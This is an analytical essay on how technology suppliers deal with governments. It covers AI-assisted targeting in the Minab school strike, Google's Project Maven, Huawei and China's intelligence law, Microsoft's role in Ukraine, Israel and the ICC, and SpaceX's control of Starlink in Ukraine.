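The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, although officials have told several news organisations that the missiles were American. One official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence of a strike on the school's site. According to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent, an officer from outside Central Command, the headquarters for US forces in the Middle East, submitted a first report in April, and Central Command has held it since. Common Dreams (2026) reported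 in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections. The Pentagon still had not released them on November 26.

Officials' accounts to reporters broadly agree on how the school became a target. The building stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and the US targeting database still listed it as military. According to Bloomberg's reporting on the unreleased inquiry, summarised in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), satellite images had shown new walls, separate entrances and a playground years before the attack. At least some analysts noticed, but nobody changed the database. One analyst recorded the changes in 2019 in a tool not linked to the database, according to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times.

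Commanders may also have had a later chance to catch the error. Three sources told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had warned of outdated intelligence and that officials skipped the checks for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

AI's role is much less certain. The Bloomberg account lists heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures, along with the old records and short deadlines. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. They said reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old satellite photographs with new ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was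 at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

These accounts are more compatible than they sound. Failing to correct a database is a human error that could have led to the same strike in 1999. But a system that cuts planning from hours or days to minutes also leaves less time for someone to check again. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that false assumptions often cause civilian deaths, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

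Outsiders do not know whether the software proposed the school or a person picked it from a list, how long anyone spent reviewing it, who saw the warnings, or whether a language model was involved. Only the Pentagon can answer these questions, which would help to settle the matter. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude, inside the Maven Smart System, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but that does not show that the school was one of them.

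### What the refusal changed

People who cite Maven as a victory for tech workers are right about Google. Employees who only wanted to avoid helping build targeting software got their wish for several years. Because of their letter, Google lost a contract its executives wanted and adopted written limits where it had none. Fortune (2026) credits the backlash with making the company wary of defence work in general. The limits on weapons and surveillance held until Google removed them in 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models for "any lawful purpose".

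The employees who wanted to keep AI out of targeting failed. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and the one that took over was keener than Google had been. By 2026 the programme had gone from drawing boxes around trucks to producing ranked lists of targets. It would probably have grown in the same direction had Google stayed, because the Pentagon wanted it to and Google's sales staff hoped it would. The employees who signed the letter might fairly answer that they claimed only to be able to choose what they worked on, not to stop an army.

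Maven also offers little evidence that staying might have given Google some influence, as Smith argued for Microsoft. While Google was on the project, its stated condition was that a human would review what the software flagged. According to The Decoder, reviewers checked the building in Minab several times, and the record was still wrong. A better condition would have covered the checking itself, such as a rule that the software must not offer a target whose latest image is years old. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. A supplier could offer these features unasked, but the customer would still have to leave them switched on.

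The government also did little to punish Google. Officials criticized the company publicly but did not exclude it from other contracts, and four years later they gave it a share of the Pentagon's cloud work. Google had made this easy by finishing the contract and helping with the handover. The Pentagon could also get the same technology elsewhere, since object detection was widely available and several firms had competed to supply it.

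## Huawei and the Chinese state, 2012–2026

Google's employees objected publicly to Project Maven and won. But foreign governments think Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, could not refuse a request from Beijing even if its managers wanted to. Nobody has published proof that Beijing ever asked Huawei to spy through its equipment, so the argument may be about a request that was never made.

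Suspicion of Huawei's ties to the Chinese state predates the law that critics now cite most. In October 2012 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives published a report on Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE. The committee complained that neither firm had properly answered questions about its relations with the Chinese government, and it advised American network operators to buy from other suppliers. It did not find that either firm had breached US security.

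The committee worried that someone could slip malicious hardware or software into a Huawei product during development, and that Huawei's technicians had authorized access to live networks because the company managed equipment for some customers. This access made Huawei more like an AI lab that runs its model as a service than one that has handed over a copy. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), later drew on the committee's work in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), an order that barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on Huawei equipment.

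### The National Intelligence Law

The standing committee of China's National People's Congress adopted the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* on June 27, 2017. Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to help with national intelligence work, "in accordance with law", and to keep that work secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request the "necessary support, assistance, and cooperation". According to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, Article 16 lets their officers enter restricted areas, question people and read files. Article 17 lets them commandeer an organization's facilities, including its communications equipment.

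The law does not define cooperation, so lawyers can argue over whether the term includes planting a back door, a hidden way into a system. It also has no clause limiting its reach to China. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, whose analysis the FCC used, noted that two comparable Chinese security laws do have such limits.

Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and submitted it to the FCC in May 2018. Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law empowers officials to demand a back door, that intelligence agents may not make a company act against its legitimate interests, and that the law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad. Huawei then had the London firm Clifford Chance review the opinion. According to Yang's (2019) *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, Clifford Chance called the analysis sound but said it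 was not authorized to advise on Chinese law. In Poland, Huawei nevertheless publicized the review as an independent legal opinion. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* points out that Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy Communist Party secretary. Neither fact makes Zhong Lun's reading of the text wrong, and the law never mentions back doors.

The lawyers whom Yang interviewed doubted that the text would help a company in practice. Lester Ross, a partner at the American firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called the point about back doors "disingenuous" because it avoided the question of how Huawei must cooperate. Another Beijing lawyer said that Huawei could not refuse to hand over data stored in China. A partner at a Chinese firm, who asked not to be named, knew of no company that had refused such a request and said that China had no "litigation path" for a refusal. This lawyer contrasted Huawei's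 position with that of Microsoft, which won its appeal over the emails in Dublin. Zhong Lun replied that such cases are rare, so the lack of a published precedent is normal.

Yahoo fought US government directives for months in 2007 and 2008, but in China it gave investigators information about the emails of Shi Tao, a journalist whom a court sentenced to ten years in prison in 2005. Foreign firms that would not comply with Beijing have generally had to leave, as Google did in 2010 when it closed its Chinese search engine rather than keep censoring results. A company with its headquarters and most of its staff in China cannot leave in this way.

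Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, argued that Huawei's lawyers had wrongly assumed that courts would enforce the limits they found in the statute. Chinese courts "are an arm of the state", he told Reynolds in *US Legal Expert*. He also rejected the argument about foreign subsidiaries, because the authorities can instruct the parent company, which controls the subsidiary. American law reaches abroad in a similar way, since the CLOUD Act covers any data a US provider controls in another country.

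According to a reply to Clarke that Huawei commissioned, the company could sue under the Administrative Procedure Law, and Chinese firms had sought relief from official acts in millions of cases. Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania also submitted a statement, which Clarke, in a note reprinted in *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*, described as largely supporting Huawei's position.

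The reply has some merit, because Chinese companies do sue officials and sometimes win. But the same law bars suits over acts of state, such as those in national defence and foreign affairs, and an intelligence agency could claim this exemption. Huawei's expert conceded to the FCC that his opinion did not take political realities into account. The FCC was not a neutral judge, since it deferred to the rest of the US government on national security and relied partly on classified evidence. However, it could quote China's chief justice, Zhou Qiang, who had told judges to resist the Western idea of judicial independence.

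### Ren Zhengfei's promise

In January 2019, Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder and chief executive, told foreign reporters in Shenzhen that he would never harm his customers and that Huawei would not meet a request to do so. Six weeks earlier, Canada had arrested his daughter Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of the United States. In February, Ren told the American broadcaster CBS that Huawei would refuse to install a back door even if Chinese law required one.

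Ren's promise to refuse Chinese intelligence demands should not change a European phone company's estimate of whether Huawei would do so, because a company that intended to comply would promise the same thing. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires secrecy, so the customer could not expect to learn of a demand afterwards either. An open refusal would be better evidence, since a company that meant to comply would have no reason to start a fight with its own government. Apple gave its customers this kind of evidence when it publicly defied the FBI at the risk of a contempt order.

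Huawei is willing to fight governments in public. It sued the United States over Section 889, a 2018 provision that stops federal agencies from buying its equipment (Mulligan and Linebaugh, *Huawei and U.S. Law*). In December 2019 it asked a US appeals court to overturn an FCC order, arguing that the regulator had denied it due process (Caixin Global, 2019). Huawei lost both cases, though it got a hearing in each, and it has no comparable record of suing Beijing.

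Ren had a good commercial argument. Huawei then earned about half its revenue outside China, and one proven back door could have destroyed that business. But Huawei might not have been free to refuse a state demand for one, because Beijing can punish private companies that displease it. In November 2020, for example, regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in a speech. Huawei also needed the state's help. Two state banks had together provided almost $10 billion for 32 of its projects since 2012, according to research cited by the FCC.

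An intelligence agency might bypass Ren. The House committee warned in 2012 that Chinese agents could recruit technicians or middle managers inside the company. Those recruits could give the agents access to a customer's network even if Ren kept his word.

None of this shows that Huawei has ever done what its critics fear. During a months-long Los Angeles Times investigation in 2019, US intelligence officials admitted privately that they had no hard evidence for the most damaging claims about Chinese control of the company. Hawes cites that investigation in *Why is Huawei So Strange?* and argues that being a Chinese maker of critical technology is enough to bring suspicion on the firm. That suspicion is unfair to Huawei if its managers are sincere, and it helps rival suppliers. But foreign governments still have to decide whom to trust with their telephone networks, and they cannot base that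 decision on intentions they cannot check.

### Who owns Huawei

Some critics hoped to settle the matter by finding out who owns Huawei, which calls itself employee-owned. *Who Owns Huawei?* (Balding and Clarke 2019) found that Ren held about 1% of the holding company and a "trade union committee" the other 99%. The employees' "shares" were contractual rights to part of the profits. Nobody outside knew how the committee chose its members. Because Chinese trade unions are public bodies, Balding and Clarke suggested that Huawei might be "effectively state-owned" if its union worked like the others.

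Hawes and Wang Jun, a law professor in Beijing, trace the arrangement to 1997 rules in Shenzhen, Huawei's home city. The rules required firms to register employees' shares in the name of the trade union, because the committee that managed the shares was not a legal person. They therefore regard the union as only a nominee. In a paper that appears in English in Pekingnology's *Who Really Owns Huawei?*, Wang adds that the employee shareholders, who numbered more than 96,000 at the end of 2018, elect 115 representatives who in practice act as a shareholders' meeting. Ren can veto some decisions, such as nominations to the board. Hawes found no credible evidence that officials had ever chosen Huawei's directors, and thought that its managers had co-opted the company's Communist Party branch.

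Hawes and Wang make the stronger argument, since they can explain the committee without assuming a hidden owner. But Hawes accepts that the shareholding does not prove Huawei is independent of the government. Ownership matters less than it seemed to in 2019. US courts can order Apple and Microsoft to hand over data even though neither has a state owner, and the National Intelligence Law would apply to Huawei whether its employees or the state really owned it.

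### What British inspectors found

Britain tried to assess the security risk by examining Huawei's equipment. In November 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owns the centre, but the analysts there, 38 of them in 2018, need the same security clearance as British intelligence staff. Since 2014 a board has overseen the centre, with the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Few suppliers have given a foreign government this much access to their source code.

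Analysts at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) completed 39 product evaluations in 2018. In its *Annual Report 2019*, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) said that Huawei had made no material progress on defects found the year before. The board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. It attributed the defects to poor engineering and weak security practice, and warned that many kinds of attacker could exploit them. The South China Morning Post reported that the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state.

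The following year, the number of vulnerabilities found had risen significantly, and one was of "national significance", though Huawei fixed it before anyone exploited it, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. The cyber security agency again saw no sign of state interference. By June 2021 Huawei had made sustained progress on individual faults, but the board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

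These reports are the best public evidence about Huawei's products. They don't support the claim that Huawei planted back doors, but they can't rule it out. An accidental flaw gives an intelligence agency a way in just as a deliberate one does, and leaves no evidence of intent. Inspectors who read source code also have to show that the software running in the network was built from that code, a property called binary equivalence. Huawei was still working on this in 2020. Operators also install updates, which earlier inspections don't cover.

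In February 2020, US officials told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei had been able for more than a decade to covertly access mobile networks through access points meant for the police, and that they had shown allies the intelligence late in 2019 (Slashdot's *Huawei Can Covertly Access Telecom Networks, US Officials Say*). Huawei denied it. Britain was among the allies that received the details, but in January 2020 it decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G network, so its government evidently did not find the intelligence decisive.

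### Sanctions and recovery

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on the Entity List. American suppliers then needed government approval to sell them chips, software and other components (Davis Wright Tremaine 2019). Huawei could still have foreign factories make chips it had designed. The department closed that route in May 2020 by requiring a licence if the factory used American software or equipment. In August it extended the rule to nearly any chip made with such tools, which almost every advanced chip factory uses. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best processors, stopped supplying it that September.

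The American rules on chip factories also led Britain to exclude Huawei from its 5G networks, which American warnings about espionage had not done. On July 14, 2020 the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Its officials had been prepared to manage a supplier they did not trust as long as they could inspect its products, but they did not think they could vouch for products that Huawei would have to redesign around unfamiliar chips.

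Huawei's reported revenue fell by more than a quarter, from about 891 billion yuan in 2020 to about 637 billion in 2021. Part of the fall came from the sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020, because Huawei could no longer get parts for it. Revenue recovered to about 862 billion yuan in 2024, after Huawei had returned to high-end phones in 2023 with a processor made in China and expanded in cloud computing and car technology.

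Huawei had also become one of the main Chinese suppliers of AI chips, sold under the name Ascend. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tighter restrictions on Chinese technology, calls Huawei a core part of China's AI industry (FDD 2026). The US and Chinese governments now both put pressure on Huawei's customers. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips could violate American export rules. China's commerce ministry answered that firms obeying the warning could violate its law against foreign sanctions. As Geopolitechs describes in *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War*, a multinational could therefore break one country's law by complying with the other's. In October 2026 China drafted its own export controls on AI technology, and it now has more reason to regard Huawei as a strategic asset.

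The sanctions also weakened Ren's commercial argument. By 2024 about 70% of Huawei's revenue came from China, so the company had less foreign business to lose if someone caught it spying and depended more on the goodwill of its home state.

### The same question for American firms

At a trade fair in Barcelona in February 2019, Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, answered the company's accusers by alluding to US surveillance. "Prism, prism on the wall, who's the most trustworthy of them all," he asked, according to Fortune (2019). Prism was the programme, exposed by Edward Snowden, through which US intelligence collected foreigners' communications from American technology companies.

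A foreign customer of an American firm can at least check whether the firm has resisted before. Apple and Microsoft both fought the US government in open court and each won a ruling, so a customer has some reason to believe such a firm when it promises to contest a demand. But contesting a demand does not guarantee that the customer's data will stay private. Congress changed the law while Microsoft's case was pending, and Yahoo lost its appeal. Secrecy can also hide a firm's resistance. Yahoo's customers did not learn until 2013 that it had fought government directives.

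In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French public data without France's consent, though he said it had never happened. European governments were already uneasy after reports that the International Criminal Court's prosecutor had lost a Microsoft email account under US sanctions. The American directive of June 2026 put AI labs in the same position. Anthropic announced the directive at once, which a Chinese firm under a secrecy obligation could not have done, but its foreign customers still lost access to the models.

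A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines depends less on the developer's promises, because the developer, whether in California or Hangzhou, cannot read its prompts or switch the model off. The customer would still have to look for hidden flaws, as the British inspectors did. That is harder with a model than with a phone network, because engineers can read source code line by line but cannot yet read a model's weights that way.

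## Microsoft in Ukraine and its limits on other states, 2022–2026

Guo Ping's joke about Prism touched on foreign suspicion that American technology firms were an arm of the US government. Microsoft had been trying to ease that suspicion for years. In February 2017 the company's president, Brad Smith, proposed a Digital Geneva Convention, a treaty that would bar governments from attacking civilian computer systems in peacetime and require them to report software flaws to the makers instead of stockpiling them. An independent body would investigate attacks and name the states responsible. The speech, published as Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), also called for the industry to act as a "neutral Digital Switzerland", committed to "100 percent defense and zero percent offense".

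Governments never agreed to such a treaty. The industry's part of the proposal became the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which Microsoft and 33 other companies signed in April 2018. CyberScoop (2017) reported that Smith had earlier wanted companies to promise not to help "any government attack anyone anywhere". The promise in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord was narrower, and covered only helping governments launch cyberattacks against "innocent citizens and enterprises". The signers did not define "innocent" or appoint anyone to judge a breach, so a company could still help a government attack a criminal gang or an enemy army. In a later statement, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord signers accepted that companies may give "lawfully bounded" technical help when a government disrupts attackers, but objected to private retaliation and to offensive cyber operations becoming normal.

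They also promised to protect all their customers everywhere, whatever the attacker's motive. That was easy to say in peacetime.

### The FoxBlade warning

About ten hours before Russian tanks crossed the border on February 24, 2022, attackers launched a wiper, a program that erases data, against some 300 systems in Ukrainian government agencies and companies. Tom Burt, the Microsoft executive in charge of countering major cyberattacks, gave that account in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2022). Microsoft was well placed to notice the attack because more than a billion devices were connected to its data centres by 2017.

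Microsoft's analysts named the malware FoxBlade and immediately told the Ukrainian government how to stop it. Within three hours they had added its signature, the pattern antivirus software uses to recognise a program, to Microsoft's Defender service. Burt then contacted Anne Neuberger, the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber matters. She asked whether Microsoft would consider sharing details of the code with the Baltic states, Poland and other European countries, according to a New York Times report quoted in NextDraft's *Shall We Play a Game?*. Microsoft helped without being ordered to, and on February 28 its *Digital technology and the war in Ukraine* confirmed that the company was sharing information with NATO and US officials.

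In the same post Microsoft stressed that it was "a company and not a government or a country". But it was also advising Ukraine about attacks on its military institutions, arms manufacturers, banks, farms and emergency services. Smith had once compared technology companies to wartime medics, who treat the wounded of both sides, but Microsoft was defending Ukraine's army, and on March 4 it announced that it would suspend new sales in Russia. *How Microsoft Found Itself Fighting A Ground War In Ukraine* (Low, 2022) reposted the New York Times report, which compared the company's role to Ford's in the Second World War.

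Nothing in the public record suggests that Microsoft helped anyone attack Russian systems, so it seems to have kept its promise not to help with cyberattacks. It did not stay neutral, but few of its customers would have wanted it to.

### Moving a government's data abroad

Until a week before Russia's invasion, Ukrainian law barred government bodies from using the public cloud, meaning computers that a company such as Microsoft runs for many customers. The government kept its data on its own servers in its own buildings, where a missile could destroy them. Parliament changed the law on February 17, 2022, and Microsoft then helped move 16 of the 17 ministries to the cloud, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft says it has provided more than $100m in tech support*. Some of the data went to data centres outside Ukraine because Microsoft president Brad Smith thought a country at war should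 disperse its digital assets, as he explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft President*.

Microsoft provided these services free. It first valued its technology support at more than $100 million. In November 2022, it extended the free services through 2023 and valued its total support at more than $400 million. The spare cloud capacity probably cost Microsoft less than the market price, which Ukraine would otherwise have had to pay.

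### The June 2022 study

Microsoft reported in *Defending Ukraine*, published on June 22, 2022, that Russian attackers had tried to destroy data at 48 Ukrainian agencies and companies. They had also tried to break into 128 organisations in 42 other countries, according to Silicon UK's *Russian Government Hackers Target Ukraine’s Allies*. Most were governments, but the targets also included think tanks, aid groups and operators of critical infrastructure. The United States was the main target, followed by Poland, the main route for weapons into Ukraine.

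According to the Associated Press (2022), Smith wrote that 29% of these attempts had succeeded and that the attackers had stolen data in at least a quarter of the successful ones. If 29% of the targeted organisations were breached, Russia got into about 37 and took data from at least nine.

Security researchers complained, with some justification, that the study contained too little technical evidence for outsiders to check it. Microsoft did not name the organisations, and it could count only the attempts it had detected, so the true success rate might be higher or lower than 29%. It also had a commercial interest in the study's lessons, since it sells both cloud services and security software. Still, few others had as broad a view of the attacks, and Microsoft could not have named hacked governments without harming its customers. In an earlier report on Ukraine, Microsoft acknowledged that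 it could not evaluate the attacks' broader strategic impact.

### Help that the supplier could withdraw

Microsoft and the US government wanted the same thing in Ukraine, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if they had disagreed. But the arrangement gave a private company unusual power over a state at war. Microsoft decided which attacks to make public and when. It ran the servers that held the ministries' data, and it could have let the free services lapse. SpaceX gained similar power over Ukraine's battlefield communications through its Starlink satellites. Moving to the cloud was still clearly the right choice for Ukraine in 2022, because Russian missiles were a more urgent danger than the possibility that Microsoft or the US government would change its mind.

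In 2025 Microsoft cut off services to another country's military, relying on its terms of service. The Tech Accord did not apply because its signers had made promises about cyberattacks, not about what customers might store in their data centres.

### The Israeli phone archive

In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence agency, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an August 2025 investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, Sariel won Nadella's support for a separate, customised area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Unit 8200's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. On Azure, the unit began storing the calls of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, aiming for "a million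 calls an hour".

The reporters interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and used leaked company documents. By July 2025 the Israeli military was storing 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the documents did not show how much belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Others said it had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. Microsoft said it had worked with the unit on cybersecurity and had not known of any surveillance of civilians, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes.

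Microsoft was already under pressure from staff and shareholders. In May 2025 an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at its annual conference to accuse the company of helping to kill Palestinians. In July, 60 investors holding $80 million in shares asked it to review how it monitored customers who misused AI. On May 15, before both events, Microsoft (2025) had reported that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud or AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or in government clouds that other companies ran.

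After the Guardian's article appeared on August 6, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again. Because the company treats customers' content as private, the investigators read Microsoft's own financial statements, documents and messages rather than the military's files. On September 25 Smith told employees that these records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information the company could not get without breaking its promises to customers.

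This limit was only partly technical, because Microsoft ran the service and could have known more. Its engineers had worked with Unit 8200 daily, and one intelligence source thought that anyone who heard the unit needed space for audio files could guess the rest. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites the Israeli newspaper Globes, which reported that Microsoft examined whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head left in May 2026. An employee with an Israeli security clearance may be legally barred from telling headquarters what a project is for. In its final account of the affair, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promised to review how it manages such clearances outside the United States and to make stricter checks before it signs national security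 contracts. It also gave employees an anonymous way to report concerns.

Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) called the decision to disable services an "important first step", but its practical effect was small. Israeli officials told local reporters that the army had backed up the data first and had lost no capability (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*). The Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the archive to Amazon. Microsoft kept the ministry as a customer, though by 2026 defence units had shifted much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. Both companies had agreed to build data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data beyond the reach of foreign regulators.

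Microsoft enforced a written rule against a foreign military that was paying it, which suppliers rarely do. No US law required this, and Microsoft acted only after journalists had found the evidence and employees and investors had complained. Berger worries about the precedent, because a security agency that fears a sudden cut-off will avoid foreign suppliers. He suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say in such decisions. If it did, a foreign army might keep or lose its service based on US foreign policy rather than the supplier's terms.

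### The prosecutor's email

In the International Criminal Court case, US policy did determine who could use the service. On February 6, 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, a few months after its judges issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The US government argued that the court had acted illegally against the United States and Israel, neither of which is a member of the court. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to Khan.

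In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider, according to Justice Info's *Life under sanctions*. Court staff said Microsoft had cancelled the account. Microsoft replied that it had been in contact with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the official and had never stopped or suspended services to the court. Smith repeated the denial to journalists in June, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

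Microsoft denied cutting off the court, but it did not deny that Khan had lost his account, and its statement did not specify who had disconnected him. Later accounts conflict. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had suspended the account in consultation with the court and had since changed its policies. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft legal and corporate affairs director, told a committee of British MPs that the court, "not Microsoft", had made the decision. Microsoft then asked Parliament to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

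Microsoft would have risked breaking US law by continuing to serve Khan, so the dispute over who turned off his account is less important than it seems. If the court turned it off, it may have been trying to protect its other staff's email. Microsoft could have challenged the order in court, as it had challenged the warrant for emails in Dublin, but there is no public sign that it did.

The US government could prosecute Microsoft, while Israel's defence ministry could only take its business elsewhere. Microsoft was enforcing its own contract in the Israeli case, but in the sanctions case it faced a legal prohibition. A French or Chinese supplier would also be expected to obey its own government's sanctions.

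A foreign customer still has to plan for both risks. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* describes European fears that Trump could use American technology companies as a "kill switch". By late 2025 the ICC was preparing to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed for the German government.

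## SpaceX's decisions over Starlink, 2022–2026

Ukraine's army depends on Starlink, a satellite internet network that its owner, SpaceX, can switch off. SpaceX is the American rocket company that Elon Musk founded and runs. Starlink has more than 11,000 satellites and roughly 13 million subscribers, according to Reuters' *What is Starshield, SpaceX’s military version of Starlink?* (2026). Since 2022 Ukrainian soldiers have used it to talk, share video and steer drones, and SpaceX has several times limited where or how they could do so.

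### How SpaceX turns coverage on and off

Customers connect to Starlink through a flat dish called a terminal. The satellites fly low and fast, so SpaceX's software needs each terminal's location to hand it from one satellite to the next every few minutes. The software also checks which account the terminal belongs to. SpaceX divides its map of the ground into hexagonal cells and chooses which cells to serve.

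SpaceX can disconnect every terminal in a coverage cell or block one terminal wherever it goes. It can limit service in a country to terminals on an approved list. It can also disconnect any terminal that moves faster than a set speed, which affects drones far more than soldiers on foot.

These settings are a stronger control than a contract term. SpaceX can change them without proving a breach or going to court, and its customer has no copy of the service to keep running. SpaceX can also see much of how its service is used. Ronan Farrow reported in the New Yorker in 2023 that Musk had told Colin Kahl, then a senior Pentagon official, that he could watch the war unfold on his laptop through a map of Starlink activity. Microsoft, by contrast, learned from a newspaper that an Israeli intelligence unit was probably breaking its written rule against mass surveillance.

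A Starlink terminal's position and speed do not show what it is being used for. A drone chasing a Russian attack drone away from Kyiv moves much like one on its way to bomb a depot. Turning off service in a cell on a moving front cuts off whoever holds the ground that day. SpaceX can enforce a limit instantly, but often only by also blocking uses it does not object to.

### Activation, Crimea and Kherson in 2022

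Just before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's military used. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals. Musk replied within hours that the service was active. In March, SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell said the company had been waiting for formal permission to operate and took the tweet as permission. The exchange was public, so nobody disputes this decision.

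The Crimea decision is better known but has often been misreported. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones, steered through Starlink, towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had secretly told engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast, and that the drones lost contact and washed ashore. Musk answered that the area had never had coverage and that he had refused an emergency request to turn it on. Isaacson then said he had misunderstood his conversations with Musk, who now told him that he had only reaffirmed an existing policy that night. The Washington Post corrected the extract it had printed.

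Musk probably refused to extend Starlink service. Isaacson, the only source for the claim that Musk cut off an attack in progress, has since corrected it. But the corrected version rests largely on Musk's word, since Isaacson was not there.

Musk gave two reasons for refusing to turn on Starlink in Crimea. He first said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later added that US sanctions barred SpaceX from providing service there without government approval, and that he would have turned it on if President Biden had directed him to. The legal reason is serious, because a December 2014 executive order bars Americans from supplying most services to the peninsula, but it is unclear what Musk would have done without the sanctions. There is also no public sign that he went against the US government, which was itself refusing at the time to send Ukraine long-range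 missiles, partly for fear of escalation.

In July 2025, Reuters reported a more damaging allegation. According to three people familiar with the matter, Musk ordered a senior engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in parts of the Kherson region, where Ukraine was driving Russian troops back. Staff disabled at least a hundred terminals. A Ukrainian military official said the outage stalled an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without specifying an error.

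The Financial Times had reported Starlink outages during Ukraine's advance in October 2022. Its report supports the claim that soldiers lost service, but not that Musk ordered it, since SpaceX might have been slow to open cells that Ukraine had just recaptured. Reuters' sources, however, said the company switched off working terminals. If they are right, this was the most serious of Musk's decisions in 2022, because soldiers in the middle of an offensive lost a service they relied on.

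### The bill and the drone limits

In October 2022 CNN revealed a letter in which SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not fund Ukraine's service indefinitely and asked the Pentagon to take over the cost. SpaceX put this at more than $120 million for the rest of that year and nearly $400 million for the following twelve months. By SpaceX's own figures, the United States, Poland and other donors had paid all or part of the cost of about 85% of the terminals, but only about 30% of the connection fees. After a day or two of public anger, Musk wrote that SpaceX would "just keep funding" Ukraine's government for free. Shotwell later told Isaacson that the Pentagon had been ready to hand her a cheque for $145 million.

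SpaceX was entitled to ask for payment, since a company cannot reasonably run a foreign army's communications unpaid for years. But for those two days, Ukraine's front line depended on how Musk reacted to criticism on social media.

At the end of January 2023, Musk wrote that SpaceX was not allowing Ukraine to use Starlink for long-range drone strikes. Shotwell said a week later that the company had never intended the service "to be weaponized" and had taken steps to limit its use on drones, though it had no objection to military communications. She did not say what the steps were. An adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky replied that companies had to choose between Ukraine and Russia.

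Many suppliers would like to draw Musk's distinction between communication and attack. It is hard to apply to a network, because a soldier sending a target's coordinates by chat and the drone that flies there may use the same dish.

### The Pentagon becomes the customer

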